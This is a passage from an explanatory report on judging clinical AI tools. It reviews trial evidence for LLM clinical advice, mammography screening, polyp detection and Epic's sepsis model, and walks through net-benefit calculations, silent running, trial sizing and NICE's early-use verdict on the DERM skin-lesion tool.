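On these figures, the main problem was that officers left most of the advice partly or wholly undone. A newer model might give better advice, but that would make little difference if officers still didn't follow it. Penda had the same problem in the 2025 study. During the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved only slightly less often than officers for whom it ran silently. Managers then coached the officers with the tool and told each one how they ranked against colleagues, and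 the tool's effect grew. The 2026 trial added no such coaching or ranking, so it may understate what AI Consult can achieve when managers push officers to act on its advice.

The trial may understate the effect for another reason. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some of the officers assigned to work without AI Consult had probably just spent weeks using it. If they had learned from it, as Korom and colleagues think clinicians did, the two groups would have become more alike.

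Requiring Penda's officers to follow red alerts could be a mistake. Jain and colleagues point out that clinicians may reject advice because of a patient's wishes, another illness or something the software doesn't know. A panel reading the record can't always see those reasons. A study in Nigeria tested how much difference it makes to have met the patient.

### The same plans judged by doctors who had seen the patient

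*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers 660 patients at two clinics in Kano. A community health worker saw each patient, drafted a plan, and revised it after receiving a language model's comments. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards rated the worker's two plans without being told which one the AI had influenced. Nobody received treatment based on the workers' plans, so the study measures the quality of decisions and can't show whether patients recovered.

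The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. After 95% of visits, they said the AI had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had seen the patients mostly disagreed. In the main blinded comparison of 450 patients, the physicians found an error in about 64% of the original plans, and AI lowered that share by less than one percentage point. It reduced missing medicines by 2.5 points but also added tests that the physicians considered useless.

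For 59 patients, academic physicians rated the plans too, working only from the notes and test results:

| Plans that raters thought had | Academic physicians reading notes | Physicians who had seen the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63.4%; 15.8 points lower with AI | 93.2%; 3.6 points lower with AI |
| A risk of short-term harm | 50.0%; 12.5 points lower | 90.5%; 5.0 points lower |
| A risk of long-term harm | 20.1%; 8.4 points lower | 47.1%; 6.5 points lower |

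All the improvements the academics saw were statistically significant, while none of those the on-site physicians saw were. This contrast is weaker than it looks. The researchers had chosen these 59 patients partly because the on-site physicians thought the original plans very harmful or rated the two plans very differently, and the two groups' estimates of long-term harm are close. The result for all 450 patients is better evidence that the AI made little difference by the on-site physicians' estimates.

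It is also uncertain whether the on-site physicians were right. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with high blood pressure, whom the AI often picked out for more treatment. The academics thought the extra treatment would prevent a lot of harm. They had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, but the on-site physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

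Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on opinion. The AI led workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each came back positive. It also led them to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. The extra tests were cheap, so a few more positives might have justified them, but the AI wasn't particularly good at identifying which patients to test.

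The Nigerian workers also had trouble telling good advice from bad. About 53% of the AI's recommendations would have brought their plans closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the recommendations they followed. If that is typical, the Kenyan officers might also have struggled to tell which advice to ignore, and a rule to follow all of it would help less than one would expect from the panel's high ratings. But the officers had different training and tools from the Nigerian workers, so the comparison only points to a possible problem.

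### Breast screening in Sweden

Evidence for a newer kind of mammography software is much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes the MASAI trial, in which 105,934 Swedish women had either standard screening, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI's output determined whether one or two radiologists should read the images, and the AI marked suspicious areas.

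The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't find and that are diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They matter because a radiologist missed some of them, and many grow fast.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
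| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Larger interval cancers (over 2 cm or more advanced) | 38 | 48 |

The researchers aimed to show that AI was not much worse, which they defined as no more than 20% more interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI narrowly met that standard. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so they don't show that AI was better, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% reduction as an established effect. The lower numbers of invasive and larger cancers are encouraging, but the researchers report them only descriptively.

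The gain in sensitivity is more convincing, but it needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which fits the 29% increase that ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports from an earlier analysis. There were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so screening found about seven more cancers for each interval cancer that AI may have prevented.

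Some of those extra cancers would have turned up years later, when they were harder to treat, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have made the woman ill, in which case she was treated for nothing. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity, and two years is too short to tell them apart.

The trial has not shown whether fewer women die of breast cancer, how many of the extra cancers are overdiagnosed, or what happens over several rounds of screening. Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, says in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that studies of later rounds and of cost-effectiveness will help show the long-term benefits and risks.

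A screening service may not need to wait for all of that. ICT&health also reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If women do no worse and radiologists are scarce, the lighter workload is a good reason to adopt the system, and a better reason than there ever was to adopt the early software that US insurers paid for. But it does not justify requiring radiologists to accept the AI's marks.

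### More polyps, but perhaps no less cancer

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software marks possible polyps on the live video. Almost every step up to the removal of a polyp seems to work. The software finds polyps, doctors notice the marks, and they remove more polyps as a result, but it is uncertain how much patients benefit.

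Patient Care Online's *AGA* (2025) reports that an American Gastroenterological Association guideline panel reviewed 44 randomised trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy, with more than 30,000 participants. The trials were large enough to show that doctors find more polyps with the software, but they couldn't show whether fewer people get bowel cancer, which can take many years to develop. Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance; ‘close tradeoff’ of cost/benefit* (2025) reports that the extra polyps found are mainly low-risk. Removing a polyp that would never have become cancer doesn't help the patient, and she may then have another colonoscopy sooner than she needed one.

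The panel also used a microsimulation, a computer model that simulates imaginary patients over years to estimate how many will get cancer. Such a model can cover the years after short trials end, but the estimate depends on what its designers assume about how often small polyps become dangerous.

In March 2025, three panels used the same evidence on computer-assisted detection (CADe) software for colonoscopy, and each reached a different conclusion. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly recommended the software in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. A panel convened by the BMJ weakly recommended against it. An American panel made no recommendation because it had very low certainty about several critical long-term outcomes (The Hospitalist, 2025).

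If the possible reduction in cancer is small and the extra colonoscopies are nearly certain, sensible people can disagree about whether the benefit justifies the extra procedures. Benjamin Lebwohl, who helped write the American guideline, says in Becker's ASC's *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains* that the panel is confident the software will lead to more polyp removals and more colonoscopies, but less sure that it will reduce cancer. Patients may disagree too. Someone whose mother died of bowel cancer might accept an extra colonoscopy that another person would dread.

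The American association, or AGA, also said that clinicians "should not feel obligated" to use the software, though it encouraged them to start as the systems improve. That encouragement seems premature if it means routine use, since a better system might simply find even more harmless polyps, and doctors who rely on it may become less skilled at working without it. The AGA planned to update its guideline within one to two years, as evidence about patient outcomes came in.

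### What trials in other fields have measured

A review can overstate the evidence by treating every positive trial as proof that patients' health improved. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, judged 40 of 54 randomised trials to be positive. But they counted diagnostic accuracy and whether patients took their medicines as prescribed as clinical outcomes, and six of their trials were of polyp detection. A trial could count as positive because it found more polyps, even if it didn't show whether finding them prevented cancer.

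Ong and colleagues separated the two in their review of 31 randomised trials in heart and circulatory disease. In 22 of them, AI had a significant benefit on the main measure. But most of these measures were things like the time a scan took or the number of new diagnoses, and only three trials had what the reviewers call a hard clinical endpoint as their main measure. All three had good results:

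| What AI did | Patients | Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysed ECGs of hospital patients in Taiwan | 15,965 | Death within 90 days | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| Supported decisions about stroke patients in China | 21,603 | New stroke, heart attack or vascular death within three months | 0.74 (0.58–0.93) |
| Guided a procedure for an irregular heartbeat, mainly in Europe | 357 | Return of the irregular heartbeat within 12 months | 0.30 (0.21–0.57) |

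A hazard ratio of 0.83 means that, at any given time, patients in the AI group died at a rate about 17% lower than the other patients. These trials show that AI can improve patients' health, and a hospital with similar patients should take them seriously. The first trial's result only just excludes no effect, so a second trial would be valuable before anyone treats the benefit as settled.

The definition of a hard endpoint leaves out some outcomes patients care about. Ong and colleagues classed the main measures of 12 trials as measures of patients' health or behaviour, which ranged from quality of life to salt intake. In the trial that measured quality of life, AI phone calls to people with an irregular heartbeat made no significant difference to it.

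When the reviewers combined three trials of AI that analyses images, they found 11 fewer major cardiovascular events per 1,000 patients (range 2 to 18 fewer). They had low certainty in this result, which was no longer statistically significant if they left out any one of the three trials. They rated only seven of the 31 trials as having a low risk of bias.

The review's total of almost 1.7 million patients is misleading, because 92% of them came from a single British trial. In that trial, general practices received AI stethoscopes and training in how to use them, but the rate of new heart failure diagnoses didn't rise.

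Results in primary care are less encouraging. Jain and colleagues found ten studies of AI published by the end of 2025, before the Kenyan trial came out. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients. One gave clinicians AI support for 184 children with asthma. In that trial, 12% of the children had attacks, compared with 15% under usual care, but the trial was far too small to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

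In the other trial, Norwegian physiotherapists were given a system that suggested treatments for muscle or joint pain based on similar past patients. After 12 weeks, about 55% of patients in each group felt they had improved. Fewer patients in the AI group had an important improvement in everyday function, 59.7% compared with 70.3%. That gap was smaller than the 15 points the researchers had set as clinically important. Many physiotherapists also barely used the system or used it to confirm what they already planned. So the trial gives little support for the tool, but it doesn't show that following its advice harms patients.

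*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, including some of the same ones, and also found limited and inconsistent effects on patients. Only two studies had planned in advance to measure safety. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, so when a tool failed to help, nobody could tell whether its advice was poor or clinicians had ignored it. The Kenyan researchers' review of red alerts is valuable partly because such information is rare.

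Intensive care has produced more evidence about survival. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients, five of AI and five of other decision support. In eight trials, the tool improved at least one process measure, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was getting worse. Two trials reported fewer deaths, and one of those tested a sepsis prediction model.

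That result suggests that predicting sepsis can save lives, but it doesn't show that the surgical ward's own tool does. Intensive care patients are sicker, and staff watch them more closely, so an alert there may get a faster response than one that reaches a nurse looking after a whole ward.

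## Estimating benefit and harm in a particular hospital

The manager may never see a trial of her ward's tool, but she can estimate what it would do there. She needs its published sensitivity and specificity, the share of her patients who develop sepsis, and a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable for each correct alert. Epic's sepsis model is a good one to practise on because researchers have tested it in many hospitals, with very different results.

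### One correct alert in eight

Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of them. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. For every 1,000 admissions, that gives:

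| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

About one alert in eight (13%) correctly identifies sepsis. Patients without an alert still have a nearly 6% risk of sepsis, so the absence of an alert is hardly reassuring.

Epic's own figures were better. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues that counted only scores from before treatment. The area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

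### Weighing false alarms against correct alerts

Whether 23 correct alerts are worth 158 false ones depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Net benefit puts both on one scale. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the formula:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives (correct alerts), FP the number of false positives (false alarms) and n the number of patients. The threshold t is the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would give antibiotics at a 10% risk of sepsis, but no lower, accepts nine needless courses for each septic patient she treats, so each false alarm counts as one-ninth of a correct alert. If she would act only at 20% or above, it counts as a quarter. Because t is a risk, it isn't the same as the alert threshold on Epic's score.

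Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the calculation to that of a wine importer who pays in euros and sells in dollars. He has to convert his costs before he can subtract them from his income, and t sets the exchange rate. For the Michigan figures, before rounding:

- At t = 10%, net benefit is 0.0231 − 0.1581 × 1/9, or about +0.0055.
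- At t = 20%, it is 0.0231 − 0.1581 × 1/4, or about −0.016.

The first result is equivalent to finding 5.5 septic patients per 1,000 admissions with no false alarms. The second means the hospital would do better to ignore the alerts, because the false alarms outweigh the correct ones by the equivalent of 16 septic patients.

Ignoring all the alerts has a net benefit of zero, but the hospital could also treat everyone as if they had an alert. At t = 5%, that gives a net benefit of +0.021, compared with +0.015 for following the alerts, so staff who are that worried about missing sepsis would do better to check every patient. On these figures, following the alerts is better than both simple policies only if t is between about 6% (the risk without an alert) and 13% (the risk with one), because only then is a patient's risk high enough to justify acting with an alert but too low without one.

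### Choosing the threshold

The right t depends on what follows the alert. It might be 2% for a quick look by a nurse and much higher for a course of antibiotics, so the hospital has to choose the response before it can do the calculation. Vickers and colleagues show how t also depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. Its benefit and harm are equal for someone with a 10% risk. If it cut the risk by a fifth, they would be equal at 5%.

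Reasonable clinicians can choose very different thresholds. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe a model that helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts 19 needless advanced operations for each cancer, and at 40% only 1.5. A hospital should therefore calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds and see whether its conclusion about the tool changes.

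Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing the cutoff score that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, because that treats the two as equally important. It also implicitly sets t to the share of patients who have the condition. If 2.9% of patients have sepsis, as in Dutta and colleagues' study, this means accepting about 33 false alarms for each correct alert. A nurse might accept that many if each alert only requires a glance at a chart, but few doctors would if each alert means giving antibiotics.

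The formula also ignores when an alert arrives. One that arrives ten minutes after the nurse has phoned the doctor counts as much as one that arrives six hours earlier. The formula assumes that staff act on every alert and that the doctor who chose t was right about how much early treatment helps. It also leaves out the cost of running the tool. To include it, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients one would be willing to run a perfect tool on to find one case, then subtracting one divided by that number. If the answer is 400, the hospital subtracts 0.0025 from 0.0055, which leaves 0.003.

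### Patients the staff had already noticed

In Michigan, the model flagged 843 septic patients, of whom only 183 (22%) had not received timely antibiotics.

If only one correct alert in five identifies a patient staff had overlooked, fewer than five of the 23 correct alerts are useful. Counting only those as benefits, net benefit at t = 10% falls from +0.0055 to about −0.013, a loss equivalent to 13 septic patients per 1,000 admissions. Staff would have to answer about 39 alerts to find one overlooked patient. At two minutes per alert, that would take 78 minutes of nursing time, which might be worth it, but giving antibiotics after every alert would not be.

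Late antibiotics don't always mean that nobody had noticed the sepsis. A doctor may suspect sepsis and still be slow to treat it, and an alert might speed up treatment or only repeat what she already suspects. A hospital can better estimate how often its alerts flag unnoticed sepsis by checking whether they come before the first order for blood cultures, antibiotics or lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

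### What version 2 improved

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can have it retrained on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations still used version 1. A team considering the Epic model should therefore ask which version it would get.

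The researchers tested version 2 in 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it. They set the alert score at each site so that the model flagged 60% of septic patients. The false alarms and net benefits below follow from their published figures:

| Per 1,000 visits or stays | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
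| Score needed to flag 60% of them | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| False alarms | 165 | 109 | 63 | 43 |
| Net benefit at t = 10% | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.014 | +0.006 |
| Net benefit at t = 20% | −0.017 | +0.011 | +0.005 | 0 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. But MetroHealth, which had the highest area under the curve, got only about a quarter of Oregon's net benefit at t = 10%, because so few of its patients had sepsis. A buyer comparing areas under the curve would have expected MetroHealth to benefit more than Oregon. The sites also could not have used one another's alert scores. At Emory's alert score of 37, the model would have flagged fewer than 60% of Michigan's septic patients.

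Michigan's results are also worse than they look. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the researchers left out the 30% of Michigan's septic patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. If they count as missed, the model flagged 42% of all septic patients instead of 60%.

Version 2 seems to depend less on what clinicians already suspect. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues ran the model at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians its scores. The area under the curve fell further there, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. They found a net benefit only at low thresholds, where a false alarm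 does little harm.

Their most useful result for the surgical ward concerns 9,704 patients who entered hospital through the operating room. About 2% developed sepsis by either of two common definitions. The model's area under the curve was 0.84 under the definition Epic had used to train it, but only 0.60 under the one US public health officials use for surveillance. The manager needs to decide which definition of sepsis she wants the model to detect before she can judge how good it is.

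### If sepsis is rarer

Suppose version 1 keeps its sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83% on a ward where 2% of patients develop sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, it flags about 7 of the 20 with sepsis and raises 167 false alarms. One alert in 26 is correct, and net benefit at t = 10% is −0.012, even if every correct alert identifies a case the staff had not recognized.

This arithmetic assumes that a tool is equally accurate in every hospital, which is often untrue. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model was less accurate in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In a hospital with sicker patients, the higher rate of sepsis can therefore increase the tool's benefit while the lower accuracy reduces it. The hospital can determine which effect is larger only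 from its own data.

### If nobody has time to answer

*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) defines "realized net benefit" as the net benefit a hospital can achieve with its actual beds and staff. In one example, a model recommends patients for intensive care when only three beds are free. Opening extra beds for the patients at highest risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then costs more.

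The same reasoning applies to nurses. In the original Michigan figures, there were 181 alerts per 1,000 admissions. If the nurses can answer only half of them and choose at random, the net benefit at t = 10% halves to about +0.003. The hospital could borrow a nurse from another ward to answer the rest, but if each false alarm among those does twice as much harm because the other ward is short-staffed, the total falls to about −0.003. It would be better to leave those alerts unanswered, and probably better still to answer the alerts with the highest scores first.

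The number of alerts also depends on whether one counts them by patient or by hour, because Epic's model keeps updating its scores and one patient can trigger many alerts. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals without retraining it. Of the patients flagged, 14.5% had sepsis, or about six false alerts for each true one. When the researchers assessed the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the figure was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number, but in this analysis it also lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53.

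### Patients for whom the tool works less well

An average can hide large differences between groups. Tuttle and colleagues report the model's accuracy by age, with an alert at a score of 25. Per 1,000 hospital visits in each age group, their figures imply:

| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 2.5 of 7.1 | 16 of 27 | 47 of 70 |
| False alarms | 8 | 87 | 299 |
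| Area under the curve | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Net benefit at t = 10% | +0.002 | +0.006 | +0.014 |
| Net benefit at t = 20% | about 0 | −0.006 | −0.028 |

The model misses almost two-thirds of septic patients under 34. Among patients over 69, like the 71-year-old on the surgical ward, it catches two-thirds but raises a false alarm for nearly a third of those without sepsis. The older group would benefit most if the alert leads to a quick check, and be harmed most if it leads to something harmful. An alert is more likely to be right for a younger patient (23%) than for an older one (14%), which suggests that using one alert score for all ages is a poor choice.

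Differences by race were smaller. Sensitivity ranged from 57% to 63%, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found no group for which version 2 performed much better or worse than expected from the group's rate of sepsis. But these studies count only sepsis that a clinician suspected, so the model can look fair when it isn't if clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group.

A similar problem can arise when a model predicts costs. One of the documented failures of clinical AI listed in *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) is a cost-based risk algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients. Costs reflect how much care people received as well as how ill they were, so a group that has received too little care can seem healthier than it is.

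### When a prediction makes itself come true

In the cases discussed so far, an alert leads to more care. Some predictions lead to less care, for example when doctors reserve a scarce or unpleasant treatment for the patients most likely to do well. An accurate model can then harm patients, and that harm can make the model look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer.

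A hospital that has been treating everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts who will be alive in six months, and the model correctly learns that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. The hospital therefore stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients it was helping. With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind:

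| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| Area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the area under the curve rises because the two groups' survival now differs more. A hospital that checked only this measure would conclude that the model was working better than before. The model correctly predicted who would die sooner under the old policy, but the hospital needed to know how much each patient would gain from treatment, which the model never estimated.

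The hospital could notice the problem by checking calibration, which means comparing predicted risks with outcomes. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. Good calibration after installation doesn't show that the model is helping, though, because in the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference.

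A helpful tool can also look worse once it is in use. If alerts from the Epic model led to early antibiotics that prevented sepsis in 10 of the 23 patients it correctly flagged, those 10 would count as false alarms. The positive predictive value would fall from 13% to 7%, even though the alerts worked as the hospital intended.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple case, in which a hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no fact about the patient. Real hospitals are more complicated, but in their simulations the problem appeared with ordinary treatment effects. It can also arise without a drug. If an insurer stopped paying for nursing care on a predicted discharge date, many patients would go home that day, and the prediction would look accurate whether or not they were ready.

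A team should therefore ask whether any score, high or low, will lead staff to withhold a treatment. If so, the team needs evidence that those patients wouldn't benefit from it, preferably from a cluster-randomised trial like the Kenyan one. Evidence that they usually do badly isn't enough, because they may be the patients who need the treatment most.

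## Choosing to refuse, test or adopt a tool

The manager's arithmetic gives her only an estimate, and nobody has shown that patients like the 71-year-old recover more often with the sepsis tool. She has more choices than buying the tool or turning it down:

| Option | When it fits | What it costs | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The local estimate is negative, or something cheaper would help more | Any benefit the tool would have brought | A good trial in similar patients |
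| Run silently | The tool works elsewhere, but nobody has checked it here | Installation, analysis and months without any benefit | Enough correct alerts that arrive before staff have acted |
| Introduce in a randomised or stepped way | The silent run went well and the benefit is still in doubt | Research staff, and some patients go without the tool for a time | Better patient outcomes, or a result that rules out a worthwhile benefit |
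| Use while gathering evidence | The need is pressing, and the hospital can limit and reverse the harm | Unknown harm to patients, and set-up money the hospital may not get back | Answers to listed questions by a fixed date |
| Adopt | Similar patients did better with the tool, or did no worse while it saved scarce staff time | Licence, training and monitoring | Worse performance, or a better alternative |

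A team can refuse a tool without proving it useless, just as a doctor can decline to prescribe a new drug without proving that it doesn't work. But the team should write down what would change its mind, so that it doesn't repeat the argument with the vendor a year later.

### Running the tool silently

In silent running, the software scores current patients but staff don't see the scores. In *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies, recommends silent running first, then a small pilot, then wider use.

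The length of a silent run depends on how many patients have the condition. The ward needs about 60 septic patients to measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. If 50 in every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it would have to score about 1,200 patients to find that many. Measuring sensitivity to within 5 points would require scoring nearly 5,000.

The team should also record when each alert would have appeared. If 38 of 40 correct alerts come after staff have ordered antibiotics, there is little point in a trial. A silent run is also the last chance to measure accuracy before the alerts start to affect patients' care.

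Someone has to decide beforehand what to do if an analyst sees a score of 90 for a patient nobody seems worried about. The team could analyse scores only after patients have gone home, or agree on a score above which the analyst phones the ward. Phoning the ward slightly spoils the measurement, but it is easier to defend to a patient's family.

### How many patients a trial needs

A silent run can't show whether the tool helps patients, because nobody acts on the output. To find that out, the hospital has to compare patients treated with and without the tool, preferably by choosing at random which patients, clinicians or wards get it.

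In a stepped introduction, wards switch the tool on one after another in random order. This suits a hospital that can't train everyone at once, since some wards would have to wait anyway. But the data without the tool come mostly from the early months and the data with it mostly from the later ones, so the analysis has to allow for anything else that changed, such as the season. Every ward may also have the tool before anyone knows whether it works, and by then it may be hard to remove.

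Suppose treatment fails for 2.0% of patients, as it did in the comparison group of the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, and the team wants to detect a fall to 1.5%. The usual approximation for the number of patients in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting the difference if it is real. The part in square brackets is about 0.0344. Dividing it by 0.005² gives 1,375, and multiplying that by 2.80² gives about 10,800 patients in each arm.

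That assumes the trial assigns patients individually. If it assigns clinicians, patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity. If it is 0.01 and each clinician sees 90 patients, the trial needs 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89 times as many patients:

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per arm, assigned individually | Patients per arm, 90 per clinician |
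|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,400 |

The Kenyan trial, with nearly 4,900 patients per arm, was big enough only for the first row. Running it for longer, so that each clinician saw more patients, would not help much. With 90 patients per clinician, the trial would need 227 clinicians per arm. With 900, it would still need about 120, and however many patients each clinician saw, it would need at least 108.

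A ward with 1,000 patients a year would take more than 20 years to complete even the individually randomised version. It could join a larger trial or measure something that changes more often. A trial needs only about 90 septic patients per arm to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who get antibiotics within an hour. Four such wards could finish that trial in a year if they assigned patients individually.

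A process measure like this can stand in for patient outcomes if earlier trials have shown that the change in care improves health in patients at the same stage of illness, as with faster treatment of heart attacks. It can also stand in if the tool replaces one step and leaves later care unchanged. If software reads a scan as accurately as the specialist it replaces, misses the same kinds of disease and leads to the same treatment, patients should do about as well as before. Faster antibiotic treatment is a less reliable guide to patient outcomes unless the wards also count unnecessary courses.

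### Using a tool while the evidence comes in

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service (NHS), often has to make this choice for many hospitals at once. In its early-use assessments, formerly called early value assessments, a committee reaches one of three verdicts. The first, according to NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, is that the NHS can pay for a technology from its main budget "while further evidence is generated" if the technology could plausibly meet a need and offer value for money, and if hospitals can manage the risks. The second is that too much is uncertain and more research is needed, in which case the technology can be used only with outside funding, such as from companies or research grants. The third is that the NHS should not use it.

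NICE wants more confidence in a technology when hospitals could not recover the costs of adopting it. The committee must also consider whether current studies will answer its questions anyway, and whether a recommendation might affect those studies. The remaining questions should be answerable within three years, except in unusual cases.

One AI tool, DERM, has received two of these verdicts. Made by the company Skin Analytics, it analyses close-up photographs of skin lesions from patients whose GPs have referred them urgently for suspected cancer. About 94% of these referrals turn out not to be cancer, and specialists are scarce. If DERM labels a lesion as benign, it can take the patient off the urgent cancer pathway without a clinician's review. If it flags possible cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist looks at the case. In its automated form, DERM belongs at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale,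 where software acts within limits.

In August 2024, a NICE committee proposed restricting DERM, a tool for assessing skin lesions, to research. In the company's data from NHS services, DERM detected 97% of all skin cancers and 95% of melanomas. The committee pointed out in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) that one melanoma in 20 could therefore be missed and the patient wrongly discharged. A clinician's review would reduce that risk but might use up the time DERM was supposed to save.

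The final version, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company gathers evidence. The company's sensitivity figures are the same as in the draft. The committee now gave more weight to how many cancers dermatologists miss. For 1,000 lesions, of which 60 are cancers, the two main comparisons imply:

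| | Cancers missed (of 60) | Other lesions correctly cleared (of 940) |
|---|---|---|
| **First comparison** | | |
| DERM | 3.6 | 689 |
| Dermatologists judging photographs | 1.8 | 676 |
| **Second comparison** | | |
| DERM | 2.4 | 423 |
| Dermatologists seeing patients | 3.7 | 728 |

The committee found no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists. This is only weakly reassuring, because neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. In the first study, the confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity ran from 84.7% to 98.1%, so DERM might miss one to nine of the 60 cancers. Still, dermatologists are a fairer standard for DERM than perfect sensitivity.

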